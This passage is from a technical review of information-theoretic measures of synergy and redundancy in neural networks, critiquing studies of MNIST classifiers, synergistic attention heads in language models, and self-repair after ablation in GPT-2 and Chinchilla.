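where p(x) is the probability of each value x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among ten equally common digits has 3.32 bits. The joint entropy H(X,Y) applies the same formula to pairs of values. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

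I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

*A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* (Ince, Giordano and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the bit with a die roll. Learning that the roll came up even cuts the possibilities from six to three, and halving the possibilities gives 1 bit of information.

In the exclusive-or (XOR) example, neurons A and B are independent fair coin tosses, and the label Y is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Each of the three variables has an entropy of 1 bit. A and Y take all four combinations equally often, so H(A,Y) = 2 and I(A;Y) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The same holds for B. A and B have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and adding Y does not change it because A and B determine Y. The two neurons together therefore carry 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit about the label, although each alone carries none. A ranking by individual information, such as the one Amjad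 and colleagues used, would put both neurons at the bottom.

### Partial information decomposition

In most networks, neurons carry a mixture of shared and separate information. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that two neurons carry about a label into four parts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either neuron, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The parts have to satisfy

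I(A;Y) = Red + Un(A)
I(B;Y) = Red + Un(B)
I(A,B;Y) = Red + Un(A) + Un(B) + Syn.

As Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, these are three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives

Syn − Red = I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y),

so mutual information alone reveals only the difference between synergy and redundancy. To get the separate amounts, researchers have to define one of the four parts, usually redundancy, and their definitions disagree even in simple cases.

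Suppose there are four equally common classes, numbered in binary. Neuron A holds the first digit of the class number and neuron B holds the second. Each neuron carries 1 bit of information about the class, and together they carry 2 bits. The table gives the decomposition, in bits, under three definitions.

| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each neuron | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
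| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

The first definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-neuron values. As Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, it compares how much information each source carries and ignores what the information is about. It therefore counts the neurons as fully redundant even though they hold different digits. BROJA, named after its five authors, finds the joint distribution with the least joint information among all those that preserve each neuron's own relationship to the label. Synergy is the information the real pair carries beyond that minimum. Shared exclusions measures redundancy by the possibilities that both neurons rule out. Learning only that at least one of the two neurons' readings is right eliminates one class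 in four, which provides log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.

BROJA gives the intuitive answer here, but no definition has every property researchers want. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three of these properties cannot all hold together: no part is negative, relabelling the values changes nothing, and information about a compound target adds up in the usual way.

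With three neurons, the parts of an information decomposition may not add up to the total. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) recounts an example in which two neurons are independent coin tosses, the third is their XOR, and the target is the values of all three. The neurons carry 2 bits in total, but any decomposition that follows a standard set of axioms counts 3. This is because each neuron's value is available either from that neuron or from the other two together, which makes three parts of 1 bit each.

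The number of parts also grows quickly, because a part can be, for example, information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. Two neurons have 4 parts, three have 18, five have 7,579 and six have over 7.8 million. For five neurons, only 31 mutual informations, one for each group of neurons, constrain the 7,579 parts, so the chosen definition largely determines their values.

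### O-information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed a quantity that scales to larger groups because it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. For n variables, the O-information is

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ_j [H(X_j) − H(all except X_j)].

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does, the opposite of the sign convention for Δ. In the XOR example, the joint entropy is 2, the entropy of each variable is 1 and that of each pair is 2, so Ω = 2 + 3 − 6 = −1. For three copies of one coin toss, every entropy is 1, so Ω = 1 + 3 − 3 = +1. With two neurons and a label, Ω equals I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) − I(A,B;Y), which is redundancy minus synergy.

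Ω can be 0 even when a group contains both synergy and redundancy. For example, if a group contains an XOR triple and, independently, three copies of another coin toss, their values cancel. The formula also treats all variables alike, so a negative Ω does not have to involve the label. If one of three neurons is the XOR of the other two and the label is an unrelated coin toss, Ω for the four variables is still −1, although the neurons contain no information about the label. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) compares Ω with the redundancy-synergy index, which treats one variable as the target, and proves that the two always agree for three variables but generally differ for more.

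### Synergy in MNIST classifiers

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) used O-information to look for important groups of neurons. They trained 20 networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and an accuracy of at least 96%. They recorded each neuron's value on the test images before ReLU, which would have turned many of the values into zeros.

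For every hidden layer and group size, they looked for the groups of neurons that, together with the label, had the lowest and highest Ω. They used the lowest value as the layer's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. For groups of six, they checked all 38,760 possibilities in a layer. For larger groups, they used a greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever neuron most improves the best group found so far. This search can miss synergistic groups. For example, if the label depended on whether an even or odd number of seven neurons were on, no smaller group of them would carry any information about it, so nothing would lead the search to start with those neurons.

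The first layer was mostly redundant and the last mostly synergistic. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early neurons detect features that many digits share, such as edges, while late neurons specialise in particular classes. They note that this seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who found overlapping information in later layers, and they attribute the difference to the limits of measuring neurons one at a time. But the results may be compatible, because a layer can contain one strongly synergistic group even if most of its neurons carry overlapping information.

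Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons matter by retraining them instead of ablating them, which avoids the unfamiliar states that ablation can create. They relied on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small sub-network that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone from its original starting weights. They kept the most synergistic group of neurons in each layer, reset its weights, froze the remaining neurons and trained again. This sub-network lost the least accuracy. Sub-networks of neurons with high individual mutual information did about as well as randomly chosen ones.

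Retraining shows that a group of neurons can learn the task, but it does not show what those neurons contributed to the network after its first training. The comparison also favours any method that avoids redundancy. Ranking neurons by individual information can select several that carry the same information, whereas minimising Ω penalises redundancy. The advantage of minimising Ω might therefore come from choosing varied neurons rather than synergistic ones.

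In a follow-up study, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained small networks on addition modulo 97, a task on which networks may memorise the training examples long before they suddenly generalise. They sorted 250 hidden neurons into 10 clusters and calculated Ω among the clusters, this time without the label. Synergy peaked before the networks generalised and fell as test accuracy rose. With strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, the synergistic sub-network generalised in fewer epochs when trained alone. But in the networks with the clearest synergy peak, the difference between this sub-network and its inverse, a control made up of the other neurons, was not very large. Clauw and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary.

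### What a Gaussian estimate can detect

To calculate Ω, an experimenter needs the joint entropy of many continuous variables, which is hard to estimate from data. Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, the method of Ince and colleagues. It ranks each variable's values, replaces the ranks with the corresponding values of a normal distribution, and assumes that the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian. Their joint entropy is then

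H = ½ log₂[(2πe)ⁿ det R],

where R is the matrix of correlations between pairs of transformed variables. Anything that does not appear in a pairwise correlation therefore has no effect on the estimate.

A Gaussian copula estimate does not detect XOR. Suppose A and B are independent normal variables, and the label is 1 when their signs differ. All three pairwise correlations are zero, so det R is 1 and the estimated Ω is 0, whereas the true value is −1. The estimate can also miss a relationship between just two variables. *Nonparanormal Information Estimation* (2017) gives the example of a variable and the square of a noisy copy of it, which a Gaussian copula treats as independent.

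The estimate can detect a simpler kind of synergy. Let Y = A + B + noise, where the three terms are independent normal variables with equal variance. Each neuron alone carries 0.29 bits about Y, and both together carry 0.79 bits, so Ω = 0.58 − 0.79 = −0.21. The synergy arises because knowing B accounts for some of the variation in Y that obscures its relationship with A. But the neurons' effects on Y add, so their functional interaction Δ is 0. The negative Ω in the last layer may therefore reflect the addition of weakly overlapping signals rather than an interaction like that of a logic gate.

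Pairwise models tend to miss synergy more generally. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated random distributions of three to nine variables with higher-order structure and fitted models containing only pairwise interactions. The models reproduced the means and covariances to within 1% on average, but their Ω was consistently too high, and the gap grew with the number of variables. Ince and colleagues show that the Gaussian copula gives a lower bound on mutual information. This bound does not carry over to Ω, because Ω adds some information terms and subtracts others, so underestimating all of them can raise or lower it.

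*SΩI* (2024) and *FMMI* (2025) train neural networks to estimate O-information without assuming Gaussian dependence. A neural estimator could be used to test whether the MNIST result holds without the copula.

### Digit labels as numbers

The label creates a separate problem. Clauw and colleagues describe it as one of the variables in Ω, with the same copula transformation as the neurons. This ranks the digits from 0 to 9 as if they were quantities, so the estimate depends on how the classes are numbered, even though the numbering doesn't affect the task. Suppose one neuron fires strongly only for nines, another only for fours, and both otherwise vary at random. If all digits are equally common, each neuron carries 0.47 bits about the label. But after the transformation, the correlation with the label is about 0.34 for the first neuron and −0.02 for the second, because four is near the middle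 of the range.

This can reverse the sign of Ω. For example, the activations of ten such neurons, one for each digit, are independent given the digit, and Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω can never be negative in this situation. The true Ω for these ten neurons and the label is +1.37 bits, but ranking the digits, with ties broken at random, and applying the Gaussian formula gives about −0.05 bits. Perfectly class-specific neurons are therefore redundancy-dominated, but the estimate makes them look slightly synergistic. This weakens the interpretation of last-layer synergy as a sign of class-specific features.

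Ince and colleagues provide a different estimator for categories, which fits a separate Gaussian to the activations in each class. Clauw and colleagues used it for the single-neuron rankings in the retraining test. In the example with two normal variables, it would recover 0.37 of the 1 bit of XOR information, because A and B have a correlation of 0.64 when their signs agree and −0.64 when they differ. Lorenz and colleagues warn that Gaussian decompositions with a discrete target can show synergy or redundancy that is clearly absent.

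A negative Ω also needs a baseline, because large groups of variables tend to have a negative Ω by default. Liardi and colleagues drew random Gaussian systems and found that about 63% of the possible three-variable systems were synergy-dominated. With eight variables, they needed more than 1,000 draws to find one system in which redundancy dominated. Clauw and colleagues searched for the lowest Ω in groups of up to 20 neurons plus the label, but they report no comparison with untrained networks or shuffled labels. The Gaussian results do not refute their finding, because trained networks are not random draws. They do make synergy in the last layer less surprising than redundancy in the first.

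### How many neurons hold a piece of information

*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) avoided the Gaussian assumption by training networks whose neurons could take only four or eight values, so the limited precision was part of the computation. In an ordinary network with continuous activations, different images almost always produce different activations, so a hidden layer in principle identifies the image and hence its label. The layer's mutual information with the label then stays at the label's full entropy, whatever the network has learned. Earlier researchers had instead sorted continuous activations into bins after the network computed them, but the resulting numbers depended on the bins and did not estimate the network's real information.

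They then calculated the full partial information decomposition, using shared exclusions to define redundancy. For each part they determined its degree of synergy m, the smallest number of neurons that gives access to it. Information available from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together has m = 1, because one neuron is enough. Representational complexity is the average of m, weighted by the size of each part:

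C = Σ (information in the part × m) / total information about the label.

C is 1 if all the information is available from single neurons, and equals the number of neurons if the information is available only from the whole layer. A one-hot code, in which each class has its own neuron, has C = 1. For XOR with two eight-level neurons, C is 1.89 instead of 2, which Ehrlich and colleagues attribute to the redundancy measure. The choice of measure also affects codes without XOR. For the two neurons in the table, which hold one binary digit each, C is 1.21 under shared exclusions, 1 under BROJA and 1.5 under minimum mutual information.

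The main experiment used 20 networks trained on MNIST, averaging 99.9% accuracy on the training images and about 95% on the test images. Three successive hidden layers had only five neurons each, because five is the practical limit for a full decomposition. C fell during training and was lower in each successive layer. Later layers cannot contain more information about the label than earlier ones, so this reflects a change in how the neurons share that information. By the end of training, an observer needed to see fewer neurons at once to read the average piece of information.

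The output format alone does not explain the decrease. When the networks had to output each digit as a four-bit binary number, a code with C = 1.46, complexity in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten epochs and then fell below 1.46. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, complexity stayed level for about ten epochs and then declined to values close to 1. The later of the two layers again had the lower complexity.

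For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues tried decomposing random samples of five neurons, but concluded that this cannot bound the true complexity. This approach misses synergy among more than five neurons, and may count information as synergistic when a single neuron outside the sample holds it. Treating groups of neurons as the units works better, because if each group contains d neurons, the true C lies between the grouped value and d times that value. Pairing the ten neurons of an earlier layer gave a similar decline over training. For large layers, the range between these bounds is too wide to be useful.

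The decrease across layers is less well supported than the decrease over training. Ehrlich and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure by Reing and colleagues, which compares the average information in groups of different sizes. This measure fell early in training but showed no consistent order across layers. The number of dimensions that the activations locally occupy also fell over training without a consistent order across layers. Ehrlich and colleagues consider their own measure better founded, partly because it orders the layers intuitively, but that is a weak reason to prefer it when the order of the layers is in question.

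Complexity was also higher on test images than on training images late in training. The gap was especially wide when the experimenters shuffled the labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. This may reflect overfitting, but part of the gap could be estimation error. Five neurons with eight activation levels each have 32,768 possible combinations, or 327,680 with the ten labels included, and the test set had 60,000 images. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* shows that independent variables can look strongly synergistic when there are fewer samples than possible combinations. Lorenz and colleagues find that small samples inflate synergy much more than redundancy, and more so when the sources carry little information about the target. The training set was just as large, but the networks' activations carry less information about the labels of test images, so synergy may be more inflated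 on those images. Ehrlich and colleagues avoid the problem for the training images by treating them as the entire population, which also limits their main result to those images.

Clauw and colleagues found more synergy in later layers, while Ehrlich and colleagues found that information there was easier to read from single neurons. In language models, studies using integrated information decomposition, a version of partial information decomposition for time series, found synergy concentrated in the middle layers. The two MNIST studies differ in layer width, activation function, estimator and how they summarise a layer. Ω does not measure unique information, and Clauw and colleagues reported the most extreme groups, whereas C averages over all the label information in a layer. Neither study's results establish the depth profile of the other's networks.

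### Information that the network does not use

All of these measures use only the activations in one layer and the labels of the inputs. Later layers therefore cannot create, hide or reverse the measured synergy, as they can when experimenters score an ablation at the network's output.

Because the measures don't depend on later layers, they are not causal. Suppose neurons A and B encode a two-class label through XOR, while a third neuron, C, carries the label directly. A and B then hold 1 bit of synergistic information about the label, but if the next layer has nonzero weights only from C, that information never affects the output. Ablating A, B or both doesn't change the output, and Δ(A,B) is 0. Even with nonzero weights from A and B, a later layer may not be able to extract the information. Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could learn from A and B, but a single weighted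 sum of the two cannot separate the classes of an XOR.

Conversely, ablation can show an interaction between neurons that have no statistical synergy. If A and B both equal 1 on every input, their entropy is zero and they carry no information about any label. But if the network multiplies its output by A × B, setting either neuron to zero makes the output zero. For an input on which the score is 1, Δ(A,B) is +1, the same as for an AND gate. An experimenter could not detect this dependence from recorded activations, because the neurons do not vary without intervention.

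## Synergistic attention heads in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measures synergy over time, mainly between attention heads. It tests how well the present state of two components predicts their next state. This is possible because a language model writes one token at a time, and the activity of its components changes from token to token. The studies of small classifiers compared activations across images instead, because an image classifier processes each image separately.

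Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took the approach from neuroscience. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* that earlier research found more synergy in brain regions responsible for complex thought and more redundancy in the primary sensory and motor areas. Urbina-Rodriguez's team wanted to know whether language models divide the work similarly.

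### Turning a head into a time series

The experimenters wrote 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. The model generated a 100-token response to each prompt. At every token, they recorded one number for each head, the length (L2 norm) of its output vector:

a(h,t) = ‖Σ_s w(t,s) v(s)‖,

where v(s) is the vector that head h computes from token s, and w(t,s) is the weight the head gives to that token when processing token t. Each head thus produces a series of 100 numbers per prompt.

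The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat. DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. For this model, the experimenters recorded the length of each expert's output instead.

The length of a vector leaves out its direction. The outputs (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, but later layers may treat them very differently. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a head's output to its length misses much of what the head encodes.

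### Integrated information decomposition

Partial information decomposition allows several sources but only one target. It can split the information that two units, such as attention heads, carry about their joint next state, but it doesn't show which unit holds that information next. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. Their method, ΦID, sorts information as redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2 or synergistic, both now and at the next step, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, Un1→Un2 is information that moves from unit 1 to unit 2, and Syn→Un1 is information that only the pair holds now and only unit 1 holds next.

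Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy as Syn→Syn and redundancy as Red→Red. Mediano and colleagues give an example of pure Syn→Syn in which two units each hold a random bit. Their next two bits are also random, except that their sum is even if the present sum is even and odd if the present sum is odd. Neither present bit alone predicts anything about the next bits, and the two together don't predict either next bit individually. But the present pair provides 1 bit of information about the next pair, which is whether its sum is even or odd.

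As in the static case, the amounts depend on how redundancy is defined. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study of attention heads used minimum mutual information. Under this definition, Red→Red is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one unit now and one unit next. The other parts follow by subtraction. Writing I(12;1) for the information that both units now carry about unit 1 next, and so on, the subtraction gives

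Syn→Syn = I(12;12) − max_j I(12;j) − max_i I(i;12) + max_j I(1;j) + max_j I(2;j) − max_j min_i I(i;j).

With so many terms, estimation errors accumulate. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIPHINE* that Syn→Syn is the hardest of the 16 parts to estimate and Red→Red the most stable. When they tested their estimator on simulated pairs with 100,000 time points, the average error was about 0.001 for Red→Red and between 0.018 and 0.036 for Syn→Syn.

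### From pairs to a rank

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads in a model and averaged them over the prompts. They then averaged each head's values over all pairs that included it. They ranked the heads from lowest to highest by average synergy, did the same for average redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first. In a model with 100 heads, a head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy would score 70.

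In every model, the middle layers had the highest average scores and the early and late layers had the lowest. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and the rest a redundant periphery. They also treated the heads as a network, with the pairwise values as connection strengths. The synergy network had shorter paths between heads, while the redundancy network split more clearly into clusters. Both results match earlier findings about the human brain.

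The scores are relative, however. They add up to zero across a model's heads, so some heads must score as redundant even if every pair has more synergy than redundancy. The experimenters also rescaled the scores to a common range before comparing models, which hides how much the scores differ between layers.

To check whether the pattern comes from the architecture alone, the paper analyses Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The earliest copies showed no peak in the middle layers, and the peak emerged gradually as training continued. This result, from one model, is the evidence for the paper's statement that randomly initialised networks have no core. The early absence of a peak may partly reflect differences in the text each copy processed. If each copy wrote its own responses, the earliest ones produced near-random tokens, which would change the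 time series even if the heads interacted in the same way. Giving every copy the same text would remove this difference.

### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

Minimum mutual information can also report synergy between units that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two units hold independent random bits, and each keeps its bit at the next step. Each unit then carries 1 bit about its own future and nothing about the other's, so the natural answer is 1 bit of Un1→Un1 and 1 bit of Un2→Un2. But the formula gives

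Syn→Syn = 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits,

which is all the information there is. Other parts take negative values to balance the total, which Galeano Muñoz and colleagues note can happen under this definition. The false synergy has the same cause as in the static example with two binary digits.

More generally, if two independent units carry a and b bits about their own futures, and a is the smaller, Syn→Syn is 2a and Red→Red is 0. A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because the length of its output changes predictably and independently of the other heads. Early heads may rank as redundant because the lengths of their outputs all vary with the type of token. The depth profile would then show where heads vary independently rather than where they combine information.

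The amount of noise also affects the balance between synergy and redundancy. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the target is the average of two correlated sources plus noise. With the paper's values and a noise variance of 1, the pair has 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 bits of redundancy. With a noise variance of 100, it has 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy, so redundancy becomes the larger of the two even though the sources combine in the same way. This example uses the static decomposition, but a similar effect could make layers with less noisy activity look more synergistic.

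Comparison with a suitable baseline would help. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling blocks of a time series, which largely preserves each unit's short-term predictability but breaks its relationship with the others. They also recommend testing the calculation on simple systems with known answers, including one that contains only unique information, and repeating it with a second definition of redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report none of these checks. When Mediano and colleagues used a second definition in their own work, the two versions of a related measure had a correlation of 0.95 across 1,053 datasets. The choice of definition may therefore matter less in practice than the example with two bits suggests, but that measure combines several of the 16 parts, so the choice could still matter for Syn→Syn.

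### Removing the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran two tests of whether the highly ranked heads matter. In the first, they switched off heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of five random orders. In the DeepSeek model they switched off experts. They scored the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities p and the ablated model's probabilities q,

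KL = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)],

averaged over the tokens of each response. KL is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The ablated model always read the text that the intact model had written, so an early mistake could not change the later input.

In all four models tested, removing components starting with the most synergistic changed the predictions more than removing them at random. The test did not include the reverse order, starting with the most redundant.

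The second test did include redundant heads. The experimenters added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the redundant heads or a random selection, and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Noise in the synergistic heads lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the redundant heads lowered it the least. The paper gives the accuracies only in a graph.

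These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads the models depend on, but not that the heads matter because they are synergistic. The highly ranked heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random selections come from the whole network, so the highly ranked heads may matter because of their layer instead. Choosing the random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

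Damage to an early layer has more layers to spread through, so position in the network could have favoured the opposite result. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also cite studies in which pruning the middle layers reduced models' performance only slightly, and suggest that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. The results on MATH are consistent with this, but equally consistent with middle layers being important for mathematics for some other reason.

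The length of a head's output vector is another possible explanation. The experimenters added part of the noise to the weights that multiply this vector, so a longer vector passes on more noise. Rescaling a head's output doesn't change its mutual information, and therefore doesn't directly change its rank. But highly ranked heads might have longer output vectors, and the experimenters didn't compare heads with output vectors of equal length.

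Most importantly, neither test measures the interaction Δ between the pairs of heads that produced the ranking. Suppose each middle-layer head contributes 2 points to a score, every other head contributes 1, and no heads interact, so every Δ is zero. Removing the middle-layer heads first would still lower the score fastest. Removing heads cumulatively measures only the joint drop for a growing group, so calculating Δ would require extra runs that remove single heads and pairs.

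Even with those extra runs, KL would be a poor score for measuring Δ, because Δ can be nonzero when the heads don't interact in their effect on the logits. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads make identical additive contributions to the logits, removing both does about four times as much damage as removing either one, so Δ is negative and the heads look redundant. If their additive contributions cancel, removing both does no damage, and Δ is positive.

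The fragility explanation has a similar gap. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that synergy is fragile because it depends on every source, while redundancy protects against the loss of any one source. This is true of information about a given target, but their target was the future lengths of the heads' own outputs. Losing information about those lengths doesn't necessarily affect the model's answers.

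### Training the synergistic heads

The experimenters also tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, while updating only half of its heads: the more synergistic half, the more redundant half or a random half. They trained each version five times.

Under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly on MATH. Under reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives rewards for its answers, training the synergistic half gave the best results. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half. Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread between runs, so a large value does not necessarily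 mean that accuracy rose by many points. If accuracy varied by 0.5 points between runs, g = 5.0 would correspond to a gain of about 2.5 points.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that synergy supports generalisation, because other research associates reinforcement learning with generalisation and supervised fine-tuning with memorisation. However, the two kinds of training also used different data. The reinforcement learning runs used MATH's own training problems, while the supervised runs used a separate dataset, OpenMathInstruct-2. Like the ablations, the experiment also confounds synergy with depth, because updating the synergistic half mostly means updating the middle layers.

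### Information decomposition as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas use results from the study of attention heads, which Rosas also worked on, in a broader argument about emergence. Researchers describe interacting heads, teams of AI agents and people working with AI as "emergent" or "synergistic", but often mean different things. Riedl and Rosas propose that, in all these cases, a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Anyone who claims emergence would then have to name the parts, the outcome and the measure, so that others could check the claim.

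They accept that the theory doesn't determine these choices. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer, and results for one may not hold for another. They also point out that the study of attention heads covers only pairs, so it could miss synergy among larger groups. Synergy in recorded activity differs from synergy under intervention, and complex joint behaviour doesn't prove that the underlying mechanism is equally complex.

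Even so, they treat the ablations as causal evidence and describe the synergistic core as "causally necessary" for capabilities that demand integration, which is a stronger claim than the ablations support. The study also doesn't fully meet their own criterion, because it measures how well heads predict each other's future activity, not whether the heads carry synergistic information about the correct answer. It better fits a weaker test they call emergence capacity, which requires only that pairs carry synergistic information about their joint future.

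More synergy doesn't always mean better performance. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did.

Riedl and Rosas also predict that networks shift from redundancy to synergy at the moment they begin to generalise. They cite the experiments with addition modulo 97 as partial support, although synergy in those experiments peaked before the networks generalised. They propose testing the prediction by checking whether O-information turns negative during the jump in test accuracy.

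### Why the depth profiles disagree

The language models have the most synergy in their middle layers, while the two studies of MNIST classifiers found other patterns.

| Study | Units | Target | Measure | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauw and colleagues | Neurons | Digit label, included as one of the variables | Lowest and highest O-information of any group found | Redundant first layer, synergistic last layer |
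| Ehrlich and colleagues | Neurons with a few activation levels | Digit label | Average number of neurons needed to read a piece of information | Fewer neurons needed in later layers |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention heads or experts | The same units' next state | Difference between average synergy and redundancy ranks | Synergy highest in the middle |

The difference in targets alone could explain the disagreement. Suppose two neurons take new random values for every input, and the label is their XOR. They hold 1 bit of synergistic information about the label but none about their own next values, so all 16 parts of ΦID are zero. In the earlier example, the two units that keep their bits have 2 bits of Syn→Syn under minimum mutual information, even if the label is unrelated to them. A layer could therefore rank first by one measure and last by the other.

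The units also differ from those in the classifier studies, which examined individual neurons. An attention head outputs a whole vector, and the vector's length is little guide to how its numbers combine. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure individual MLP neurons, so their profile doesn't apply to units of that kind.

Differences between language models and classifiers can't be the whole explanation, because the two classifier studies disagree with each other even though they used the same digits and labels. Clauw and colleagues' result could match the first half of the language-model profile, where synergy rises with depth, but Ehrlich and colleagues' could not. The choice of measure therefore probably explains some of the disagreement. Researchers could test this by giving language models the same kind of target as the classifiers, for example by decomposing the information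 that pairs of heads carry about the correct next token.

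## How later layers compensate for an ablation

When an experimenter ablates a unit, every later layer receives altered input and may change its output. In language models these changes often offset much of the damage, an effect called self-repair. Researchers first noticed it while working out how GPT-2 small completes sentences that contain two names.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

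The model performs this task mainly with 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others pass this information to the last token, where it steers attention away from John. Three heads called name movers then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The score fell by only 5%, and other heads now raised the logit of the right name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the most direct influence backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while the rest attended to both names or mainly to the repeated one. Ablating heads one at a time can easily miss backups like these,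 so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for components whose ablation effect grows once the main heads have been ablated.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the redundancy, as it can in image classifiers.

### Direct and total effect

Self-repair is the gap between a unit's direct effect and its total effect. Suppose a later unit B reads unit A, and the score equals A + B. Ablation changes A's activation from 2 to 0. The direct effect of A is how far the score falls if B stays at its intact value, so here it is 2. The total effect is how far the score falls if B can respond to the ablation, which is the ordinary drop D(A).

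| B's rule | B before | B after | Score before | Score after | Direct effect of A | Total effect D(A) | Δ(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = A/2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B = −A/2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B = 2 − A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The direct effect is 2 in every row, but the total effect ranges from 0 to 3. In the first row, B passes on part of A's signal, so ablating A removes more than A's own contribution. In the second row, B normally cancels half of A's contribution, and ablating A also removes that cancellation. In the third row, B contributes nothing until A is ablated, then replaces A's contribution completely.

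In each row, the total effect equals the direct effect plus Δ(A,B). A later unit that compensates for an ablation therefore has a negative interaction with the ablated unit and counts as functionally redundant with it. This is also true in the second row, where B opposes A, much as the worm neurons ASE and ASH oppose each other.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a set of factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer or MLP block at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. They measured direct effects with direct logit attribution, which applies the model's unembedding to a single component's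 output.

They expected an ablation to cost at least as much as the direct effect, since it might also break later components. In most layers it cost less. To find out where the difference came from, they added up the changes in every later component. For an ablation of attention layer m, the compensatory effect is

CE(m) = Σ_{l>m} [a′(l) − a(l)] + Σ_{l≥m} [b′(l) − b(l)],

where a(l) and b(l) are the direct contributions of attention layer l and MLP block l to the top answer's logit, and the primes mark their values after the ablation. The second sum starts at m because each MLP block comes after the attention heads in its own layer.

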